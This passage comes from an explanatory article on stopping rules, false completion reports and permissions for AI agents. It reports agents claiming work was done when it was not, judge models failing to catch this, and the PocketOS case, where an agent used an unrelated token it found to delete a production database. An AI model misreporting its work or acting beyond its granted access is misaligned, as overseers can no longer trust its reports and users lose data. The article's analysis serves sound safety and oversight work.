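A penalty can also teach a model to give up. If 100 more steps would add 0.2 in penalties and give it a 5% chance of success, worth 0.05 on average, the model scores better by stopping at once. Developers can avoid this by applying the penalty only to runs that succeed. Golubev and colleagues also penalised long runs when training the coding agent described earlier, but their overall scores don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the training.

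*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (2025) comes closer to measuring the effect. It describes training Qwen models to answer questions using search or code, with a reward that favoured correct answers reached in few tool calls. Compared with training for correctness alone, this reduced tool calls by up to about 70% at similar accuracy. The 70% figure comes from the best of several settings, and the tasks were questions with known answers. On work that nobody can score automatically, pressure to make fewer calls might lead an agent to skip steps where it would have checked its work.

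### Why no procedure can predict every ending

A model can have some chance of stopping at every step and still run forever. Suppose $h_t = 1/(t+1)^2$. The model stops with probability 25% at step 1, 11% at step 2 and 6% at step 3, and the probability never reaches zero. But the product above approaches one half, so half of all runs would never end. An agent that keeps repeating itself might behave roughly like this if each repeat makes the next one more likely.

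Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out a program that can read the code of any agent loop and always report correctly whether it will end. If a program $H$ could correctly predict whether any program would halt on any given input, someone could write a program $D$ that takes the text of a program, uses $H$ to predict what that program does when given its own text, and does the opposite. If $H$ outputs "halts", $D$ loops forever, and if $H$ outputs "runs forever", $D$ halts. When $D$ is given its own text, $H$'s prediction about $D$ is therefore wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

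This result, known as the halting problem, applies to agents with a shell. A user can ask such an agent to run any program and finish when the program does, so predicting whether the agent's run will end would require predicting whether the program will.

The proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with $N$ bits of memory has at most $2^N$ states. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, it eventually halts or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, waiting long enough would therefore show whether it halts, but even one kilobyte of memory allows about $10^{2466}$ states, far too many to wait through. Agents also draw their commands at random and receive replies from outside, so returning to an earlier state doesn't prove that an agent is stuck.

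The halting problem rules out only a method that works for every program. Many particular loops are easy to judge, and a developer can write one of those. Wang and colleagues note that the scan of 6,549 agent projects mentioned earlier was cautious and did not count an exit that depends on the model as a limit.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes a loop in which one model drafts an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises. The loop always ends within $T_{\max}$ rounds, whatever the models write. The proof is short because a counter rises by one each round, and no setting can switch off the rule that halts the loop when the counter reaches $T_{\max}$. An earlier version of the project made the stronger claim that the drafts must converge on a single fixed text. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because nobody has shown that a model's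 revisions always bring drafts closer together.

The proof also depends on every round ending. If a command waits for a key press that never comes, the step counter doesn't advance, so a harness needs a time limit on each tool call as well as a cap on steps. If an agent has started a background script, as Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*, the script keeps running after the cap ends the run.

A cap also doesn't make the task more likely to succeed. If a job needs 30 steps, every run with a cap of 20 fails. The harness doesn't undo the first 20 steps, so the user may be left with a half-converted project that no longer runs.

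### When another step is worth its cost

An ideal rule would continue exactly as long as continuing pays. Let $G(c)$ be the expected value of stopping with context $c$, and $k$ the cost of one more step. The best value the agent can achieve from here, $V$, satisfies

$$V(c_t) = \max\bigl\{\,G(c_t),\;\; \mathbb{E}[V(c_{t+1}) \mid c_t] - k\,\bigr\}$$

The agent should take another step when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

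$$\mathbb{E}[V(c_{t+1}) \mid c_t] - G(c_t) > k$$

Suppose a correct repair of `primes.py` is worth $5 to the user, and after the edit there is an 80% chance that it is correct. Running the program costs 3 cents and would raise that chance to 95%, because the agent could fix any errors it found. The increase is worth 75 cents, so the agent should run the program. Rereading the file afterwards might raise the chance to 95.2%, but that is worth only 1 cent, less than rereading would cost, so the agent should stop.

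The formula has $V$ on the right, not $G$, because some steps help only later. Writing a test adds nothing until the agent runs it. If the rule compared only the next step's gain with its cost, the agent would stop before writing the test. This rule is safe only if the gain, once it drops below the cost, stays there.

The cost $k$ also has to include possible damage, such as the confusion that 40 emails with last year's price could cause.

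In practice nobody knows $G$. A model can estimate its own chance of being right, but the estimate comes from the same weights that produced the work. Harnesses therefore use signals that are easier to measure, such as whether the work is still changing.

### A stack of rules on one run

Shrivastava's loop combines four such signals in a "halt cascade". After each round from the second onwards, the harness goes through these rules in order and halts at the first that holds:

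1. The critic has approved the draft.
2. The draft's meaning has changed by less than 0.06 in each of the last two rounds.
3. A quality score has not risen since the previous round.
4. The loop has reached its cap of six rounds.

For rule 2, a small separate model turns each draft into a list of 384 numbers, $e_t$, that represents its meaning. The change is one minus the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

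$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

A value near zero means the two drafts have nearly the same meaning. Rule 3 uses another call to a language model to score the draft between 0 and 1, based partly on how well it fits the source passages.

The run below is a real one. The question was whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, and the reference answer is "no".

| Round | Words in draft | Change in meaning | Quality | Outcome |
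|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | | 0.54 | Continue |
| 2 | 82 | 0.144 | 0.62 | Continue: large change, higher quality |
| 3 | 110 | 0.027 | 0.64 | Continue: only one small change so far |
| 4 | 162 | 0.007 | 0.62 | Halt under rule 2 |

By round 4 the draft was ten times as long as the first one, and its meaning had almost stopped changing. The quality score had also fallen, so rule 3 would have halted the loop in the same round. Since all four rules halt the loop, their order affects only which reason the harness records, not when this loop ends. The order matters more if the endings have different consequences. For example, when an agent finishes its work on the last step the cap allows, a harness that checks for completion first reports success, and one that checks the cap first reports an error.

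Shrivastava compared several policies on 60 HotpotQA questions. All the policies used the same recorded drafts, so the differences in their results don't come from one policy getting better drafts by luck.

| Policy | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Quality, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's approval and the cap | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Small changes and the cap | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
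| All four rules | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Always one round | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring round, picked afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The full cascade needed the fewest rounds of the three rule-based policies. However, it used more than twice as many tokens as running all six rounds, because rule 3 needs a quality score every time. $k$ should therefore also include the tokens used to decide whether to stop. Rule 1 made no difference, although it comes first.

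The single draft scored at least as well as the draft after six rounds, which is the result that counts most against the whole approach. The difference of 0.030 could be chance. On these questions the expected gain from a second round was about zero, so the best rule would have been to stop after the first draft. The writer, the critic and the judge were all the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which may be too weak to improve its own answers. A stronger model, or a loop with tools that bring in new information, could gain more from later rounds.

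Rule 2 would need changing for an agent with tools. If the agent is waiting for a long test suite and checks on it every minute, several steps in a row will look identical, and the rule would halt a run that is going well.

Choosing the best-scoring round raised quality by 0.115, far more than any stopping rule did. Part of that gain is luck, because the highest of six noisy scores is likely to be one that noise pushed up. To the extent that the gain is real, the harness should save every draft and return the best one. That is easy with paragraphs of text, and an agent that edits files could do the same by saving a copy after each step.

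## Stopping too early and stopping too late

A run stops too early if the task is unfinished and more steps would have been worth taking. It stops too late if the agent keeps working after the task is done or after more steps can no longer help. An agent that stops early may admit that work remains. If it reports the task as done when the state of the system shows otherwise, the report is a false completion. A false completion can also happen without an early stop, as when an agent rightly stops working on an impossible task but claims success.

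A rule that prevents one of these errors tends to cause the other. Suppose a working search tool gives a useless result for 40% of queries, independently of each other, while a broken one gives nothing else. The harness can't see which kind it has, so it abandons the tool after $k$ useless results in a row:

| $k$ | Chance of abandoning a working tool within $k$ searches | Searches wasted on a broken tool |
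|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4% | 3 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 5 |

Changing $k$ reduces one error but increases the other. A better signal can reduce both. For example, if a working tool gave useless results for only 10% of queries, two useless results in a row would be as informative as five are here.

Most benchmarks record only whether a run succeeded, so stopping too early and stopping too late count as the same failure. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two errors using 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as turning on a lamp. At each step the agent sees one first-person image and isn't told whether its last action worked. It must end the run with a report, which a program compares with the simulator's hidden state. One score counts the runs that reached the right state, and a second counts only those in which the agent also reported it correctly.

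Two of the 20 models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, each reached the right state in about 40% of runs. Doubao also reported it correctly in 37.1% of runs, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%, largely because it kept going until it ran out of steps. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were more prone to the opposite error, reporting states that did not exist. When Chen and colleagues told the agents whether each action had worked, more runs reached the right state, but reporting improved only in models whose reports already matched the state fairly well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for correct reporting was only 1.3 points below its score for reaching the right state, so a large gap isn't inevitable. Coding agents get far more feedback than these agents did, so the sizes of these gaps probably don't apply to them.

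### Claims of work that was never done

An airline's agent might tell a customer that it has changed her reservation and refunded $686 when the database shows neither. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted cases like this in 9,876 recorded runs of τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark scores each run by the final state of its systems, regardless of what the agent told the customer. The runs came from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

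Advani sorted the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. Messages that used words such as "successfully" and admitted no failure counted as false completions. Messages with wording such as "I cannot" counted as honest failures, and those with both kinds of wording or neither counted as ambiguous. Human labels for 200 of the messages matched the automatic labels 91.5% of the time.

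False completions made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks. Most runs succeeded, so false completions occurred in about one in ten airline and retail runs and one in 270 telecom runs. Their share of failures also varied widely between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Before a false completion, Qwen tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

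The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customers there can inspect their own phones. A customer who replies that the internet is still slow gives the agent a reason to continue. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the benchmark's only domain of this kind, has just 15 false completions, and differs from the other domains in more than one way.

Some results from Wang and colleagues, who also surveyed the 17 frameworks, fit the hypothesis. They report on the telecom tasks in a mode with no customer, where the run ends when the model calls a tool named `done`. GPT-4.1 ended 63 of 114 tasks with a score of zero, and GPT-5.5 ended 30. In one run, the model called `done` when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. These figures are better evidence of early stopping than of false completion, because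 a zero score doesn't prove that a model claimed success.

Advani found a higher overall rate of false success claims, 75.8% of failures, in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The measurement is cleaner because the agents wrote "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody had to interpret their wording. However, the figure is a poor estimate of how often current agents make false claims. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are far behind current ones, and the figure covers only failed runs with an explicit status, from the two agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Many of the false claims came after a series of calls that only read data, on tasks that required a change.

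Agents may be especially likely to report a task as completed when something blocks the remaining work. Wang and colleagues tested this with scripted conversations in which an agent had done the first of two steps, such as moving a meeting, and still had to do the second, such as notifying the participants. They removed the tool for the second step and added a note that another system would handle it. Across nine models, the share of responses that reported the task as completed rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the second step had not been done. Some models may have meant only that they had nothing left to do themselves, a reasonable reading of the note. But in a follow-up that varied the two changes separately, removing the tool raised the rate of false completion reports in all eight models.

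A report can also mislead by omission. Suppose a user asks for the total of three spreadsheets, but one is missing. The agent adds up the other two and reports "the total is $41,200." The sum is correct for those two files, but the agent hasn't said that the third is missing. The message contains none of the phrases on Advani's list, yet the user is likely to act on it as if the task were complete.

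### Progress reports checked against the real state

Advani looked only at the end of each run, but Wang and colleagues also checked what models reported along the way. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, they told the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags. The tags meant that the agent still needed information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. To check each tag, a program replayed the conversation up to that message and determined the correct stage from the state of the simulated phone and account. The replay could not distinguish the first two stages, so either of those tags counted as correct before the first change.

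The table gives the share of correct tags for four OpenAI models in order of release.

| Model | Before any change | Partway through | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 nearly always tagged the stage wrongly in the middle of a task. Most of these wrong tags named an earlier stage, as if the agent had not changed anything yet. Among the five models whose worst stage was the middle, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task complete too soon. A harness that relied on these tags would sometimes have ended an unfinished run, but more often it would have missed changes the agent had already made.

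GPT-6 Astra has the opposite weakness. It tagged all 726 mid-task points correctly, but gave 70 of the 135 points after completion a tag for an earlier stage. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were also more accurate mid-task than after completion, when they were right about 64% of the time. A harness that waited for a "completed" tag from these models would keep many finished runs going.

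Much of this apparent error by GPT-6 Astra could be caution about what counts as finished. Of the 135 points, 18 came after the agent had correctly transferred the customer to a human, and 42 came after the problem was solved but before the customer had confirmed it. The agent never used the "completed" tag at any of these 60 points. It was right at 65 of the remaining 75. Waiting for the customer to confirm that the phone works is sensible, and many human agents would do the same. However, the researchers detected confirmation by searching for words such as "fixed" and "thanks", and the pattern doesn't establish why the model waited.

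The format of the reports caused a separate problem. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in structured data, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of them. The original parser rejected every tag from GPT-6 Astra, so it scored 0% at all three stages until the researchers removed the wrapper. The table shows the corrected scores for both models. In a real product, a harness with the strict parser would have received no usable progress report from the most accurate model in the middle of a task. All four models ran with little or no reasoning and might do better with more.

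### Who checks that the work is done

One safeguard is a second model that reads the run and judges whether it succeeded. Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a smaller model for this. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts on about 300 runs from τ²-bench and measured AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false completion a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

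The highest score any judge reached was 0.640, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. Giving it the full specification of the task produced 0.632, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. Three of the judges rated runs with confident closing language as much more likely to be complete, whether or not they were, and false completions contain that same language.

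Much simpler classifiers, which Advani trained on the frequencies of words and word pairs in the runs, did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks they had not seen. If a company had people review 10% of its runs, one such classifier would find 72% of the false completions, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged would be false alarms. It also needs examples from the same business, since its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so a current model might score considerably higher than 0.65.

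Both kinds of checker infer the state of the world from text. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, has the harness check specific claims against recorded tool results. Before the run, someone the system trusts writes down which items the answer must contain, which calculations are allowed, and which dates and entities the evidence must cover. To finish, the agent submits a certificate that lists each claim, the tool results behind it and the calculation that connects them. For the share of the workshop's costs in the earlier example, a certificate of this kind might contain:

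```
item          share per person
value         34.50
evidence      result of step 2 (price page: hall, $900)
calculation   (900 + 40 * 12) / 40
```

An ordinary program, with no language model in it, then performs these checks:

1. The certificate belongs to this task and this record of tool results.
2. It contains every required item and no forbidden extras.
3. Each cited result exists, came from a successful call, and covers the right entity and dates.
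4. The task's rules allow the calculation.
5. Repeating the calculation gives the stated value.

If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and the run continues. This is one way to build the completion check $C_t$ in the stopping condition given earlier.

Liu compared the method with three alternatives on 22 synthetic tasks, such as looking up a value or adding up figures from records. Each run started either with all the necessary evidence in the record or with a gap the agent could repair. Each method had 66 runs of each kind, and the agent could make up to four decisions and three extra tool calls.

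| What decides whether the run may end | Ended without support, from an incomplete start | Wrongly continued, from a complete start | Supported answers, both starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing critic | 47 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 84 of 132 |
| Existing critic with its controller | 40 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 92 of 132 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 64 of 132 |
| Certificate | 0 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 97 of 132 |

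The results for the language model that read the full record show the trade-off between stopping too early and stopping too late. It allowed less than half as many unsupported endings as the existing critic with its controller, but it rejected 21 answers that were ready, so it produced the fewest supported answers. The certificate avoided both errors because it used better evidence instead of a stricter threshold.

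Compared with the critic and its controller, the certificate added about 0.9 decision turns, 4,653 tokens and a quarter of a cent per run. It hardly increased the number of supported answers, from 92 to 97 out of 132 runs. The controller's other 40 runs had unsupported endings, while the certificate's other 35 ended with no accepted answer. The main benefit is that a user can see that those 35 runs failed.

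The zero is partly due to the design, because Liu wrote both the checks and most of the faults they had to catch. Three types of fault outside the original set are a fairer test. On those, the certificate allowed none of 18 unsupported endings, compared with six for the controller. That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the tasks are synthetic.

Liu is explicit that a valid certificate shows only that the record supports an answer, not that the answer is true. The workshop's certificate could pass all five checks even if the share was wrong because the hall's page showed last year's price. Check 3 could have caught this only if somebody had required a price for the right year in advance and the record included the page's date. Errors by the software that writes the record can also go undetected. The program stores a hash, a short code calculated from the content, to detect later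 changes to the record, but the hash would still match if the software had recorded a false price in the first place.

The method also needs a task whose answer breaks down into items that a program can recalculate, such as a budget or many database queries. A request to make a report more persuasive has no such items. For code, the nearest equivalent to recalculation is a test suite, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

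A harness that can read the state of the task directly can check progress without proof from the agent. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight models on 12 scripted tasks of two steps each. Under the common rule that a message with no tool call ends the run, 53.8% of runs completed the task. Another 45.5% stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted, and the simulated user had nothing to add. When the harness checked the state and prompted the model to continue with the remaining steps, using default values where necessary, 81.1% of runs completed the task.

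The wording of that message was crucial, because without permission to use default values, the agent completed only 40.8% of tasks with the same check. In the comparison with the common rule, the simulated user gave the same permission, so the check itself probably accounts for much of the improvement from 53.8% to 81.1%. However, the message came from the system instead of the user, which may also have affected the result. A completion check can prevent an early stop, but it helps only if the agent has some way to continue.

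### Searching after the search tool has failed

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents try something else after five irrelevant search results in a row, as people usually do. For each HotpotQA question, the agent had ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a tool to search them and a tool to submit an answer. It could take up to eight actions. Depending on the run, the search tool worked throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, broke partway through, or never worked. When the tool was broken, it returned a paragraph from a different question.

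Before each action after the first, the researchers copied the conversation and used the copy to ask the model whether the last result had been useful. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it could not influence the agent. For some models, they asked afterwards, using recordings of the runs. The models called a broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Otherwise, they nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions.

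Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest case of stopping too late. With a search tool that never worked, the model got five useless results in a row on 284 of 300 questions. Without intervention, it answered one of those 284. When the harness removed the search tools at that point and told it to answer, it got 114 right (40%). In one run, it recalled at step 6 that someone named Barlow was in a band, which was relevant to the question, but kept searching.

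The 40% depends on the kind of question. HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen in training, so Haiku could answer from memory. Forced answers to questions about a company's private files would usually be guesses. The benchmark also scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, but many users would rather be told that the search failed than get 170 wrong answers along with 114 right ones. A harness could apply the same rule but ask the model to report the failure instead of answering.

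It would be simpler to write the rule into the instructions. Zhang and colleagues told some agents to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row, and compared this with a harness that enforced the rule. Success rates alone could not show whether an agent was following the evidence, because an agent that always answers at step 6 might score just as well. They therefore compared runs at the same step:

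$$\Delta = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

Both probabilities concern what the agent does next. $\Delta$ is positive if the agent stops because useless results have piled up, and zero if it stops after a set amount of time.

| Model | $\Delta$ with no rule | $\Delta$ with the rule stated | $\Delta$ with the rule enforced |
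|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.31 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

The last column is positive by design, since the harness does the stopping. The middle column is more informative, and shows that two models partly followed the stated rule while the other two answered early whether or not the results had been useless. Stating the rule changed the overall success rate by less than two percentage points in every model, while enforcing it raised the rate by 2.6 to 6.4 points. Showing three of the models a running count of useless results at every step didn't make them stop when the rule required, so the problem isn't that they lose track of the count.

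Haiku's results were less favourable to enforcement. On 200 questions, averaged over all the conditions, it scored about 52% unaided, 56% with the rule stated and 61% with the rule enforced. But it scored 66% when the prompt set a price for each search. That prompt also told it how many actions it had and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so the price may not have caused the improvement. With this prompt, Haiku answered almost every question, whatever the evidence, which was a good policy because the benchmark didn't penalise guessing.

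Other prompts reduced late stopping by causing early stopping. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B that it could answer from its own knowledge, it did so before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions where the search tool would have recovered after three failures. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode had a similar effect. The model answered from memory on 97% of the questions where the tool never worked, up from 11%, but it also answered too soon on 47% of those where the tool recovered after two failures.

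The enforced rule can also stop a run too early. A threshold of five failures worked best in preliminary tests, but in the main experiment every tool that recovered did so after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five, the rule ended the search just before it would have worked. Compared with having no rule, the rule lowered the success rate by about 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. A developer would have to choose the threshold from data on how the actual tool fails.

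Many agents already note irrelevant results in their reasoning before the next action, so the rule can be applied without asking the model an extra question. A program that searched for such wording nearly matched the original rule's success in three of the four open models. It didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely writes down a judgment.

Stronger models may need the rule less. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose stopping partly followed the evidence. It still used up all its actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate from 40% to 51% when a tool was permanently broken, but by only 2.2 points across all conditions, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 questions.

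### Loops that no limit covers

Haiku's useless searches ended after eight actions because the harness had a cap. Some programs have no working cap. The scan in *When Agents Do Not Stop* flagged 74 possible endless loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. They counted a loop if it could keep making costly calls or adding to the agent's record with no effective limit on the repeated part.

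One example comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform for building AI applications. The function below is a simplified version of code that sends requests to Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models:

```python
def moonshot_generate(messages):
    reason = None
    while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
        reply = call_model(messages)
        reason = reply.finish_reason
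        for call in reply.tool_calls:
            if call.name == "$web_search":
                messages.append(reply)
                messages.append(tool_message(call))
            else:
                break
    return reply
```

The function sends the conversation to the model and checks why the output ended. If the model has called the web search tool, the function adds the call and a tool message to the conversation, then returns to the top of the `while` loop and sends the longer conversation. The loop ends only when the model produces an output with no tool call, which it usually does, perhaps after two or three searches. But a model that behaves like the agents in Zhang and colleagues' experiment could go on searching, and nothing in the function would stop it. Each round would also cost more as the conversation grew.

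The `break` near the end exits only the inner `for` loop. If the model's first call is to a tool other than web search, the function leaves the `for` loop without adding anything to the conversation, and `reason` is still `"tool_calls"`. The `while` loop therefore sends the model the same text again. The model is fairly likely to make the same call, and the function will repeat the request until random sampling produces something else.

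Now suppose that a developer uses this function in an agent with a cap of ten steps:

```python
for step in range(10):
    reply = moonshot_generate(messages)
    ...
```

The cap counts how often `moonshot_generate` returns. If the function makes 500 requests to the model without returning, the agent is still on its first step. A spending limit also misses these requests if the agent adds up costs only after the function returns. A time limit on each request to Moonshot won't stop the loop if every request finishes quickly. In Bisheng, the function that calls `moonshot_generate` is inside a wrapper with "limit_check" in its name, but a check outside the `while` loop can't count the rounds within it.

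The limit has to cover the part that repeats. The simplest fix is to replace the `while` loop with one that runs at most, say, eight times and then returns an error. A time limit on the whole call to `moonshot_generate` would also work if it can interrupt the function. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop*, developers sometimes leave out the step limits that frameworks offer, set them to values that have no effect, or put them outside the loop they need to limit. Similarly, two agents can keep answering each other's messages indefinitely if their limits don't cover the exchange between them.

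The 47 projects are 0.7% of the 6,549 scanned, but the others may also contain endless loops. The manual review found that most of the scan's warnings were correct, but it didn't measure how many loops the scan missed. It also excluded loops whose lack of progress can't be seen in the code, such as an agent that searches for the same thing in slightly different words. The 68 confirmed loops could run forever, but many may always have ended after a few rounds because the model stopped calling tools.

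## How broad permissions turn wrong steps into damage

The damage from a mistake depends on the agent's permissions as well as on the model. An endless loop that only sends requests to a model wastes money. One wrong command can do far more harm if the agent has access to a company's live database, but may do nothing if it doesn't.

### Permission, intention and need

Suppose a user asks an agent to correct a spelling mistake on a company website whose code is on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code. The agent signs in with the user's access token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. Three sets of actions matter here:

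- The permission, $P$, is everything the token allows. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an older type of GitHub token can give an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that make changes, and they work in any repository open to the user.
- The intention, $I$, is everything the user would agree to, which here means correcting the word and leaving the rest alone.
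- The need, $N$, is the smallest set of actions that gets the job done, such as reading and editing one file in one repository.

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access the job requires, so $P = N$. The task doesn't need the excess, $P \setminus N$, but an agent can still use it when it takes a wrong step.

Permissions can also be too wide and too narrow at once. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that fixed limits may block something the task requires while allowing access to something sensitive and unrelated. For example, the token might let the agent edit the website and the payroll code but not run the command that publishes the corrected page.

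A task can also need more than the user intended. If the misspelled word is in a template that thirty other pages share, the agent should probably ask before changing it. Harm is possible even when $P$ and $N$ match exactly, because an agent with permission to edit one file can also empty it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege for agents into five levels. Applied to the earlier run in which an agent emailed 40 workshop participants, they might look like this:

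| Level | What it limits | In the workshop run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which tools the model can see | Search, shell and email, but no payments |
| Calls | Whether this step needs this tool | No email until the budget is finished |
| Arguments | Recipients, paths, amounts | Only the 40 participants' addresses |
| Data | How much a tool returns | Names and addresses, but no medical notes |
| Delegation | What a subagent receives | Search only, for a subagent that looks up prices |

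A limit at one level can fail if another level leaves a way around it. For example, an agent with a restricted email tool can still send mail if its shell access allows it.

### Why agents get a person's full access

A coding agent on a laptop usually runs under its user's account, and the operating system treats its commands like the user's own. Unless something restricts it, the agent can read the user's documents and use any passwords and tokens saved in files. Giving it less access takes extra work, and somebody has to decide in advance what it will need. *Authorization Architectures* attributes the habit of granting broad tools and credentials at the start to agents' flexibility, which is why people want them in the first place.

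Excess access was common long before agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites an analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Some unused permissions exist for emergencies, but those can hardly account for an excess this large.

According to the same paper, such excess permissions persist because the people who hold them mostly never use them. An employee who could delete the customer database may work for ten years without ever thinking of it. An agent that searches the whole computer for a way around an error is much more likely to find the unused permission and try it.

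### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, meaning the live one that its customers depended on. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, later published its own. Together they give this sequence:

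1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Its credentials didn't match.
2. It looked for another token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway one request to delete a volume, which is a unit of storage similar to a hard drive. Railway's system carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation.
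4. The volume contained the production database. The backups stored with it disappeared too, and the newest one PocketOS could still use was three months old.
5. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.
6. Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on April 27, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

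To finish the task, the agent needed to find a working staging credential or ask the user where to find one. The user intended it to work only in staging, but the token gave access to everything in the account. If the token had worked only for domains or only for staging, the same request would have returned an error.

Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, argues that this was Railway's fault because every Railway token had full access and nobody could create a narrower one. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, contradicts him by listing narrower tokens, including one for a single project and environment. But he concedes that the token page didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to too much access. Both therefore agree that this token had far more access than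 its purpose required and that its owner could easily have missed this.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote before the recovery and relied on Railway's documentation, which stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. The recovery supports Railway's claim that another copy existed. But PocketOS couldn't reach that copy on its own, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could restore anything.

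Neither company is neutral, and the press reports mostly repeat their two accounts. However, Railway confirmed the facts that were most embarrassing to it, including the immediate deletion. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee likewise told another customer, who had deleted the wrong production volume on April 13, that such requests take effect immediately and permanently. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with AI-generated text in a database of AI incidents, also reports a 30-hour outage. The 30 hours are probably how long Crane had been waiting for an answer, because his customers were by then working again from the old backup.

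The agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had broken its rules. The guess is plausible and fits the events. But the model wrote this explanation afterwards, from a context that contained the deletion, the rules and Crane's question, and it had no separate record of why it had produced the earlier command. Moreover, the rule it quoted forbade destructive Git commands, and the deletion was a request to Railway. A rule in the context could only make such a request less likely, whereas a token with narrower permissions would have made it fail.

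### 48,000 files behind 614 links

The PocketOS agent used a credential nobody had meant it to use. The agent in a September 2026 case seems to have had a legitimate reason to delete files but misjudged which files its command would reach. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account in Russian.

A developer asked Claude Code to refresh a copy of a project on a Windows computer. The existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found there.

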